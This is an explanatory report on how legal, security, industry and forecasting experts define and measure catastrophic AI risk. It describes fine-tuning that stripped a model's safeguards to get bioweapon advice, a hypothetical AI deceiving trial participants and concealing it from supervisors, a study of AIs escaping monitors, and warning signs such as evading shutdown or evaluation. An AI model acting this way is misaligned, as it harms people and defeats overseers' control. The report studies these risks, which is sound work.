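# How experts in law, national security and industry assess catastrophic and existential risk from AI

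## What is being assessed, and who assesses it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, very large harm, such as mass deaths or enormous economic loss. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists wrote much of the early literature on both. Legislators, military officers, AI companies, insurers and professional forecasters now have to assess these risks too, because their laws, war plans, product releases, insurance policies and forecasts depend on those assessments.

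Experts' assessments of AI risk are hard to compare. A legislator who writes "catastrophic" into a statute may mean an incident that kills 51 people, while a forecaster may mean the death of a tenth of the world's population. Some assessors give a percentage, others a ranked list or a rule about what a company must do.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Congress defined "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in federal law in 2022, in an act that also covers pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. The definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress did not set a minimum number of deaths or dollar losses for that harm.

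Philosophers use "existential" more broadly. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Suppose AI systems permanently took power from every government but left several billion people alive in reasonable comfort. That could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have lost its say over its own future, but not on the federal definition, which requires extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives another reason why extinction alone is a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

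Security analysts tend to measure a crisis against the state's ability to deal with it. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, places emergencies and disasters at the lower end of a scale, where local and regional authorities respond. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response and is at first more than the state can manage. An existential event would overwhelm every state. The same attack might therefore be a disaster for a large, rich country and a catastrophe for a small one. Drexel and Withers advise security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which they consider nearer and less speculative than extinction, and which often resemble dangers the US government already plans for.

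### Routes to disaster

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or run a cyberattack. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. One possible cause is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

AI could also start or widen a war that no government wanted, by giving commanders a false warning or by acting faster than they can follow. CNAS gives the example of accidental weapons exchanges that begin in AI-enabled command systems. In the slowest route, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, people hand key decisions to AI and end up less able to shape their own lives. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US security practitioners,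 listed "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" among the threats that respondents could choose.

These routes overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the MIT study, has one category for people who use AI as a weapon and another for dangerous capabilities, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. It acknowledges that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding up the risks by category may therefore count the same disaster twice.

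### How large a harm counts

California has one of the lowest thresholds. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. In the text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss above $1 billion. (A frontier model, for this purpose, is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.) The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

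- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law often paraphrase this wording loosely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, gives the figure as "50 or more" and lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the deaths and damage, whereas the statute makes them conditions. The legislature also excluded some harms, including any risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The definition would therefore not cover a US military system that escalated a crisis during lawful operations, which is a risk that worries security analysts.

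The number 50 was a drafting choice. An earlier version of the California bill had "more than 100 people", according to an Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislators first used 100 deaths in their own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They later changed it to "more than fifty people", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted a virtually identical definition in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has "100 or more".

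Researchers who survey experts set their own thresholds for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses two. The lower one is an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The higher one is a global catastrophe, in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Ten percent of the current world population is about 800 million people.

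| Harm that counts | Source | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | SB 53, in AGORA | None |
| At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute | Before the end of 2050 |
| For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
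| More than 10 million deaths | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Before 2050 |
| Deaths of more than 10% of people alive, within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Human extinction | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Next 50 years |

The rows are ordered by death toll, and the dollar figures do not rise in proportion. The damage works out to $20 million per casualty in California, $2 billion per death in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller event and $100,000 per death in the MIT study. Nobody proposed these figures as prices for a life, but a respondent who thinks mainly about financial damage is answering a different question from one who thinks mainly about deaths, even when both read the same words. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their own scale, which groups lasting authoritarian rule with 1 million deaths when it might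 belong closer to 100 million.

The labels also conflict. An AI-run cyberattack that killed 60 people could meet California's test for a catastrophe but would rank as "substantial" on the MIT scale. That level covers 1 to 99 casualties and is below "severe", which runs up to 1 million deaths.

Two people with the same beliefs about AI risk can therefore report very different figures. In an invented example, two analysts both think that over the next 25 years AI has a 50% chance of causing an event that kills at least 50 people, a 5% chance of causing one that kills more than 10 million, 2% of killing a tenth of humanity and 0.5% of causing extinction. If a pollster asks the first analyst about the smallest event and the second about extinction, the first will report a 50% risk of "catastrophe" and the second 0.5%.

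Assessments also differ in the period they cover and the causes they count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two groups who disagreed widely about existential catastrophe by 2100 disagreed much less about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years. California's legislators require only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, so a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's expert help could qualify. A forecaster considering catastrophes "directly caused by AI" might leave the same attack out. Some questions set no threshold of harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked separately how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years, and a respondent could give a high figure while expecting few deaths.

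### The forms an assessment takes

The most familiar form of assessment is a probability. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, recall a precedent in their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the probability that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. A probability is useful for that kind of decision if it comes with a defined event and a date. P(doom), the informal version used in AI circles, often has neither. If the event is defined, an analyst can multiply its probability by the size of the harm to get the expected harm. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore outweigh a likely but modest one.

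Some experts doubt that probability estimates are worth having. The research organization RAND (2024), which prepared the assessment Congress had ordered, included a section on why its analysts did not focus on probabilities. They compared hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world each could affect.

Other assessors rank threats. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to pick their top three and, for some questions, gave three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. A ranking helps an official decide what to work on first, but it doesn't show how large any threat is in absolute terms, since even the top-ranked threat is unlikely if every threat on the list is.

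Legal standards usually don't specify a probability either. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, so an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening can be foreseeable. Lawmakers can choose a stricter test. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of New York's bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The same accident would probably not meet that test.

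AI developers assess models against capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which safeguards must be in place before it releases a model that can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company publishes these rules in a safety framework, which SB 53 now requires of the largest developers. Crossing a threshold shows what a model could help someone do, but not how likely anyone is to try.

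An insurer expresses its judgment of a risk as a price. If a policyholder faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the insurer adds its costs and a margin for uncertainty. If it cannot estimate the chance, it may refuse to cover the risk. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no reason to charge more because a disaster could cause $1 trillion in losses, so even an accurate premium is little guide to the worst outcomes.

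### What each profession asks, and what it does not know

Lawyers ask who owed a duty to whom, who must prove what, and who pays. Their training focuses on harms that have already happened to people who can sue. They have no special expertise in judging whether a model could help build a weapon, so they will rely on expert witnesses. Compensation requires a working court and a defendant with enough money, and neither is certain after a catastrophe.

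Security analysts assess what an adversary could do as well as what it says it intends, because intentions can change quickly. They also look for signs that a threat is approaching, a practice that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this practice to AI. Looking for an adversary suits misuse better than it suits the risk of people gradually handing decisions over to AI, where there may be no adversary. Analysts cannot fully see foreign systems, and they also have trouble checking American ones. Shanahan and Reiner write that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test and verify AI.

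Developers test what their models can do. They know their own systems better than anyone outside, but they also sell the products they are judging. A successful test proves that a capability exists, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it does not, because the testers may not have found the right way to elicit it. CNAS lists "latent capabilities" among the technical problems. Laboratory tests also cannot show how well a hospital or a power company will defend itself.

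Insurers estimate risk from past losses. This works well for car accidents, which are numerous, similar and mostly independent of one another. AI has produced no comparable record of catastrophes, and a single flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day.

Forecasters draw on all of this evidence and try to word questions so that the answers will eventually be known. Some, called superforecasters, have proven records on short-range questions about politics and economics, but no one has such a record on questions that will not be settled until 2100.

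## Legal scholars who would act before the risk is proved

Several legal scholars think the law should act before an AI disaster happens, because nobody can establish the probability of the worst disasters in advance, and such a disaster could leave nobody able to sue. Some want AI systems to need regulators' approval before release, while others want courts to impose very large damages after small accidents.

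### What surveys of lawyers have asked

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter carried out the main survey of legal academics, *Protecting Future Generations*, which they first circulated in 2021. They questioned 516 people at leading English-speaking and common-law universities. Professors made up 88.6% of the sample, and 80.4% of participants were at least somewhat liberal, according to a summary by Riley Harris.

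Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should. On average, they wanted people living a century or more from now to have about three times the protection they have now. In Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), Martínez and Winter reported that 74.5% saw feasible, predictable ways for the law to influence the future at least 100 years ahead, and 40.9% saw them for 1,000 years ahead.

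The survey also asked about particular subjects, and AI came last. The Environmental Law Institute published the results:

| Subject | Share who saw predictable, feasible legal ways to influence the long-term future |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 84% |
| Animal welfare | 78% |
| Space governance | 74% |
| Global poverty | 74% |
| Nuclear war | 66% |
| Synthetic biology | 65% |
| Artificial intelligence | 56% |

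These percentages measure participants' confidence in the law, not how large they thought the danger was. A professor who expected AI to cause human extinction but thought no statute could prevent it would have answered no. Participants also had little AI law to judge by. Climate change had already produced decades of treaties and lawsuits, whereas ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

Winter is not neutral, since he founded the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that concentrates on protecting future generations (Hear This Idea, *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, 2021).

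Martínez and Winter did not ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no later survey of lawyers appears to have done so. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) came closest, with a question on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans in all domains, would arrive in 2026. Of 84 respondents, 77.4% said no and 9.5% said yes. The editor drew the respondents from a personal network and warned readers not to treat them as representative.

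John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the first empirical study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. Bliss asked how these advocates choose their goals and how they can represent people who do not exist yet, but did not poll them on probabilities. One interviewee said lawmakers ask how they can think about the subject with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

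### Rules for deciding without a known probability

American lawyers have a standard formula for how much care a risk demands. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, a person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

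B < P × L

Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and would prevent an accident costing $10 billion. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million, and a company that skips the test is negligent under the formula. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $10 million and the company may skip the test. The threshold is 0.5%. A harbor's accident records give a court some idea of how likely a barge is to break loose, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. If one expert witness puts the chance at 5% and another at 0.01%, the company is negligent by the first estimate but not by the second.

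In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, described a way to weigh costs and benefits without first choosing a probability. His method, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is the probability at which the spending breaks even, and officials can then ask whether the real probability is likely to be that low.

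For example, suppose a government spends $200 million a year to prevent an AI catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion. The implied probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 5 million a year. An official who thinks the real probability is at least 1 in 100,000 a year should conclude that the government is spending too little, because the expected loss is then at least $10 billion a year. This assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth, the implied probability rises to 1 in 500,000, and the official's conclusion still holds.

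It is easier to say that a probability is above 1 in 500,000 than to say what it is, so Posner's method can settle some cases that the Hand formula cannot. But the method still requires a monetary value for the disaster, and someone who thinks the real chance is 1 in a billion will reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, criticizes the broad form of the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify action before its likelihood is established. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he objected that regulation creates risks too. Delaying a new drug protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both approval and delay. Sunstein suggested replacing the broad principle with a narrower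 "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign even rough probabilities.

One way to apply such a principle is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In this invented example, a government decides whether to require a license for advanced AI:

| Policy | If AI goes well | If AI goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| No license | Gain of $100 trillion | Loss of $1,000 trillion |
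| License | Gain of $50 trillion | Loss of $50 trillion |

A government that follows maximin would choose the license, because its worst outcome is a loss of $50 trillion rather than $1,000 trillion. An official who compares expected values would choose the license only if the chance of AI going badly were above 5%. If the chance is 1%, the government that follows maximin gives up $40 trillion in expected gains.

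Sunstein acknowledges this drawback. In *Maximin* (2020) he wrote that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators, but can make sense when the worst outcomes are terrible and their probabilities unknown. He also warned about technologies that might bring "miracles", because a very large possible gain is as hard to ignore as a very large possible loss. AI may be such a technology, which makes it a difficult case for his principle.

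### Regulating AI as a technology

Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, law professors at Alabama, Utah and UC Davis, think the case for maximin holds for AI. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that governments should regulate AI itself, including how companies design and train it, as well as particular uses such as credit scoring or hiring.

Arbel and colleagues begin with an experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta language model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a bioweapon. But a regulator who checked only the model Meta released would have missed the danger.

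The article gives several other reasons for starting early. Many risks come with the technology wherever people use it. Copies of a model are easy to distribute and hard to recall. A separate law for each harm would leave gaps and would not cover harms that nobody has thought of yet. The article also describes an OpenAI training run in which a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident, although it harmed no one, because a similar mistake with a more capable system might be impossible to undo.

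They do not accept that lawmakers must choose between present harms, such as discrimination and fraud, and a possible catastrophe. A law that requires companies to submit systems for review because of discrimination gives regulators a chance to spot a more dangerous system later, and legislators can amend an existing law faster than they can write a new one. Lawsuits over small failures can expose a faulty system before it does widespread damage. Concern about extinction can in turn bring money and political attention to laws that also protect privacy. (Other lawyers think the catastrophic focus draws attention away from present harms.)

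On costs and benefits, Arbel and colleagues point out that the uncertainty runs both ways. Skeptics say the risks of AI are speculative, but so are many of its promised benefits. To the objection that maximin would sacrifice those benefits, they give four replies:

- Many of the likelier benefits bring harms with them. Automation may raise output and also put people out of work. Regulation also need not mean a ban.
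- Avoiding extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains, since human life is already very valuable and people will go on inventing things without superhuman AI.
- Governments can relax the rules in an emergency, for instance if they need powerful AI to deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic.
- There is a moral duty to take the safer route when the stakes include everyone's survival, and later generations can still decide to speed up.

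The last reply is stronger than the others because a society that delays AI by ten years can still build it, whereas extinction is permanent. Delay would also do irreversible harm, however, to people who die of a disease that AI might have cured in those ten years. The emergency reply works only if developers could build the necessary system in time after years of slower progress. The authors address this problem by arguing that a small gain in readiness for unknown threats cannot justify leaving AI unregulated.

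The argument also depends on regulation making the worst outcome less bad. In the invented example above, a license that simply drove developers to another country could leave the loss at $1,000 trillion, and maximin would then give no reason to require the license. Arbel and colleagues agree that effective regulation needs international cooperation, but they argue that the most advanced research is concentrated in a few places, mainly the United States and China, and that strict American rules would make American offers to cooperate more credible.

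*Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by Noam Kolt, makes a related case about rare and extreme events that past experience gives people little reason to expect. Kolt argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent such events because the costs fall on society at large, and that most regulatory proposals of the time dealt with more immediate harms. The dangers he lists include AI systems that manipulate public information or destabilize political institutions, so a black swan in his sense need not kill anyone. He calls for "algorithmic preparedness", which he compares to how governments prepare for pandemics and financial crises.

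Arbel and colleagues, drawing on Kolt, recommend several kinds of regulation at once, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. Safeguards that rely on the same faulty test would fail together much more often.

### Charging companies for disasters that have not happened

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, had mainly researched climate policy, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). To reduce AI risk, he would rely on lawsuits more than licenses. Tort law lets injured people sue those who harmed them, and the prospect of paying damages should make companies careful. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that incentive fails for AI because most of the expected harm lies in disasters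 so large that no one could compensate the victims. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $100 billion or $10 trillion in damage, so the law gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

Weil proposes two changes. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Anyone who sues for negligence must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that "don't build the system" does not qualify under current law. The plaintiff may lose, then, if nobody knows how to make a model safe. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

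The other change is to punitive damages, which a court adds to the money that compensates the victim. Weil wants courts to use them in smaller cases to charge a company for the larger disaster it risked. For example, if training and releasing a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss that nobody could compensate, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the same conduct also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident the company could pay for, punitive damages for that accident would have to be $10 billion for the company to expect to pay $1 billion for the larger risk.

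In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is $2 billion in expected harm. Punitive damages of that amount would be divided among the participants, so each would receive $20 million as well as the $100,000.

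Accidents differ in how much they reveal about catastrophic risk, and Weil adjusts for this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). His formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S, is:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
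- C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm one would have expected from the company's conduct.
- E<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, it is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

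The elasticity terms are there because a developer could otherwise escape punitive damages by preventing small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk.

Assuming the two elasticities are equal, the formula gives the same $10 billion award as the simpler calculation. If the 1-in-10 accident does $10 million of harm to one person, C<sub>P</sub> is $10 million and C<sub>T</sub> is $1 million, so the award is ten times N. Weil suggests that juries can estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done. This works only if the accident was close to certain. Here it would put C<sub>T</sub> at $10 million and cut the award to $1 billion, so the company would expect to pay only $100 million for creating $1 billion of risk. Likewise, the $2 billion award in the clinical trial example covers the full risk only if the injuries were almost certain.

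### Objections to the liability proposal

The main difficulty is estimating N. Weil suggests that experts test a model for each route to disaster, estimating the chance that it is capable of the harmful act and the chance that it would carry out the act if it were. If those chances are 10% and 1%, the chance of the harmful act is 1 in 1,000. Adding up the expected harm from every route tested gives a minimum figure, since the experts will not have thought of every route.

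Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts can do this well. He expects juries' estimates to vary widely and miss much of the available information, and he thinks companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Variation between juries could change awards enormously. In the $10 billion example, a jury that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would award $1 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 100 would award $100 billion.

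Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, even if its designers never write one down. A regulator has to make that estimate before release, whereas a jury makes it after a system has failed in a revealing way. The jury's advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Weil also says damages should reflect what a reasonable person would have believed when the company trained or released the system. Experts may use the accident to identify which dangers to investigate, but under his rule they must not raise their estimates of the probability because it happened.

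Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that a legislature could remove. They are also wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation because due process limits their size, and a legislature could not remove that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in the clinical trial example is 200 to 1. Weil cites some precedents for high multiples and argues that his proposed awards serve a recognized purpose, deterring conduct that compensation alone would not.

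Bankruptcy also remains a problem, because the punitive award may be more than the company can pay. Weil would charge a company that created a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction a millionth of the loss that extinction would cause. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, that comes to $80 billion, without counting future generations. An article in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability, under which frontier AI companies would jointly cover losses that one of them could not pay. Weil points out that spreading liability among several parties raises the maximum payment by less than a factor of ten. He would require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money, could not release the system. It is an open question whether insurers could provide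 that much coverage.

Mark Geistfeld, who is drafting principles on AI liability for the American Law Institute, objects to strict liability itself. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), he argues that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it would greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury. Weil cares more about deterrence than compensation, so higher costs for risky systems are part of what he wants.

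Weil concedes that causation also limits the proposal. If terrorists modified a model that Meta had released openly and used it to build a bioweapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But no court would hold Meta liable if Chinese developers learned from its model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system caused a disaster. Weil therefore accepts that open release may need direct regulation.

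He also accepts that his scheme depends on warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Punitive damages would not deter a company that expects its system either to work perfectly or to destroy everything. Mandatory insurance would help only if the insurer took the possibility of smaller accidents more seriously than the company did.

Under Trout's alternative, the government would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk, whether or not an accident had occurred. In return, it would cover disasters that private insurers could not. The probabilities would come from a survey of experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of their colleagues to put a risk above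 1%, and 30% do so, those who gave that answer are paid more. Developers would also take part, but the government could ignore a company's own answer when setting that company's fee.

This method encourages honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also notes that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe, so in that case the fee would serve only as a deterrent.

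Arbel and colleagues want AI systems to be approved before release, with lawsuits in a supporting role, because they expect courts to be overworked, AI harms to be hard to trace and penalties to come too late. Weil answers that agencies know less about frontier models than the companies do. He argues that an agency can require known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, and a company that must pay for its risks has a reason to find out. In February 2026 he was still presenting strict liability, mandatory insurance and punitive damages as a package at Harvard Law School.

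### Finding out what the risk is

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University starts from governments' lack of knowledge about AI, a problem for all these proposals. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, writes that governments cannot regulate transformative AI effectively "just through normal legal methods". She notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, consider AI an existential risk, while LeCun considers such fears ridiculous. Governments have no good way to judge who is right. Frontier models can serve almost any purpose, and even their makers cannot fully explain how they work. Trade secrecy keeps outsiders from studying the models as a regulator might study a car, by buying one and taking it apart, and no outside laboratory can reproduce the largest ones.

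Hadfield therefore wants new legal institutions before new safety standards. In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran, and what they know about a model's capabilities and dangers. They would not have to meet any particular standard. Hadfield also proposes a register for autonomous AI agents and a market in which private companies compete to provide regulatory services.

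The register would give the government some power as well as information. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. If one company reported a dangerous capability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the affected models, and customers would have to stop using them. Hadfield can justify the register without estimating the probability of catastrophe, because it covers models that governments do not yet understand, whether or not they turn out to be dangerous. Officials would still not learn from it about dangers that developers had failed to find.

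## What US national-security practitioners expect

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked 111 people, most of them current or former government staff, about the threats from AI. Most respondents put deliberate misuse among their top three concerns. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but most thought AI was much less likely to kill millions of people.

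### Judging a threat that has not occurred

Analysts usually break a threat into the attacker's capability, the attacker's intent and the target's vulnerability. An attacker is dangerous if all three are present. Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a city's water supply. An AI model that writes attack code would increase the group's capability, but the attack would still fail if the water company had already fixed the flaw the code exploited. Some cybersecurity experts in IST's survey therefore worried more about badly defended utilities than about new kinds of attack. One expected AI to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations".

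An AI system that escapes control may have no intentions in the human sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) instead uses "propensities", meaning how often and why AI systems act to undermine control against their developers' wishes. A model that could switch off its own monitoring but never tries to has the capability without the propensity.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise because leaders misperceive each other, as when one government mistakes another's defensive arms buildup for preparation to attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in their survey report. Officials who misjudge AI may rely on it too much for one task and dismiss it for another, so their beliefs about what it can do matter even if those beliefs are wrong.

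Tabletop exercises are another way to study events that have not happened. Officials act out a crisis and find out where their plans fail. An exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, because the organizers chose the scenario. IST drew on tabletop exercises and crisis simulations to write its questions.

Researchers have also run such exercises with AI models as the players. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had one model play an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another play its monitor, and a third narrate the story and decide after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. More capable models were better monitors but no better at escaping. The researchers still estimated that monitors would succeed only 9.4% of the time against an AI rated 400 points above them on a chess-style scale. They acknowledge that describing an escape in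 a game is very different from carrying one out.

In IST's indications-and-warning framework for loss of control, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a model hides its reasoning, gets around shutdown mechanisms or changes its behavior to evade evaluation. The framework has five warning levels. At level 0 nobody has seen these signs, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems people are using, or several research findings that point to the same problem.

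RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus among experts on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. A veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefense pointed out in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that people can also see warning signs and still not act, recalling that the 9/11 commission blamed a "failure of imagination".

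### The official words for probability

US intelligence analysts have standard terms for how likely an event is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, gives two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them:

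| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the survey's median estimate of a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years counts as "unlikely." A journalist could accurately call the same figure a one-in-three chance, which sounds much more alarming. Most respondents put the probability of human extinction below 1%, a range for which the scale has no term.

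Under the directive, intelligence analysts should examine alternative outcomes, particularly when an improbable event could have a very large effect, and name signs that would change their estimate.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might put the chance of a coup at 50% on very little evidence. Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. The rules grew out of two intelligence failures, the 9/11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check how analysts express uncertainty, and an earlier version of the directive followed in 2007.

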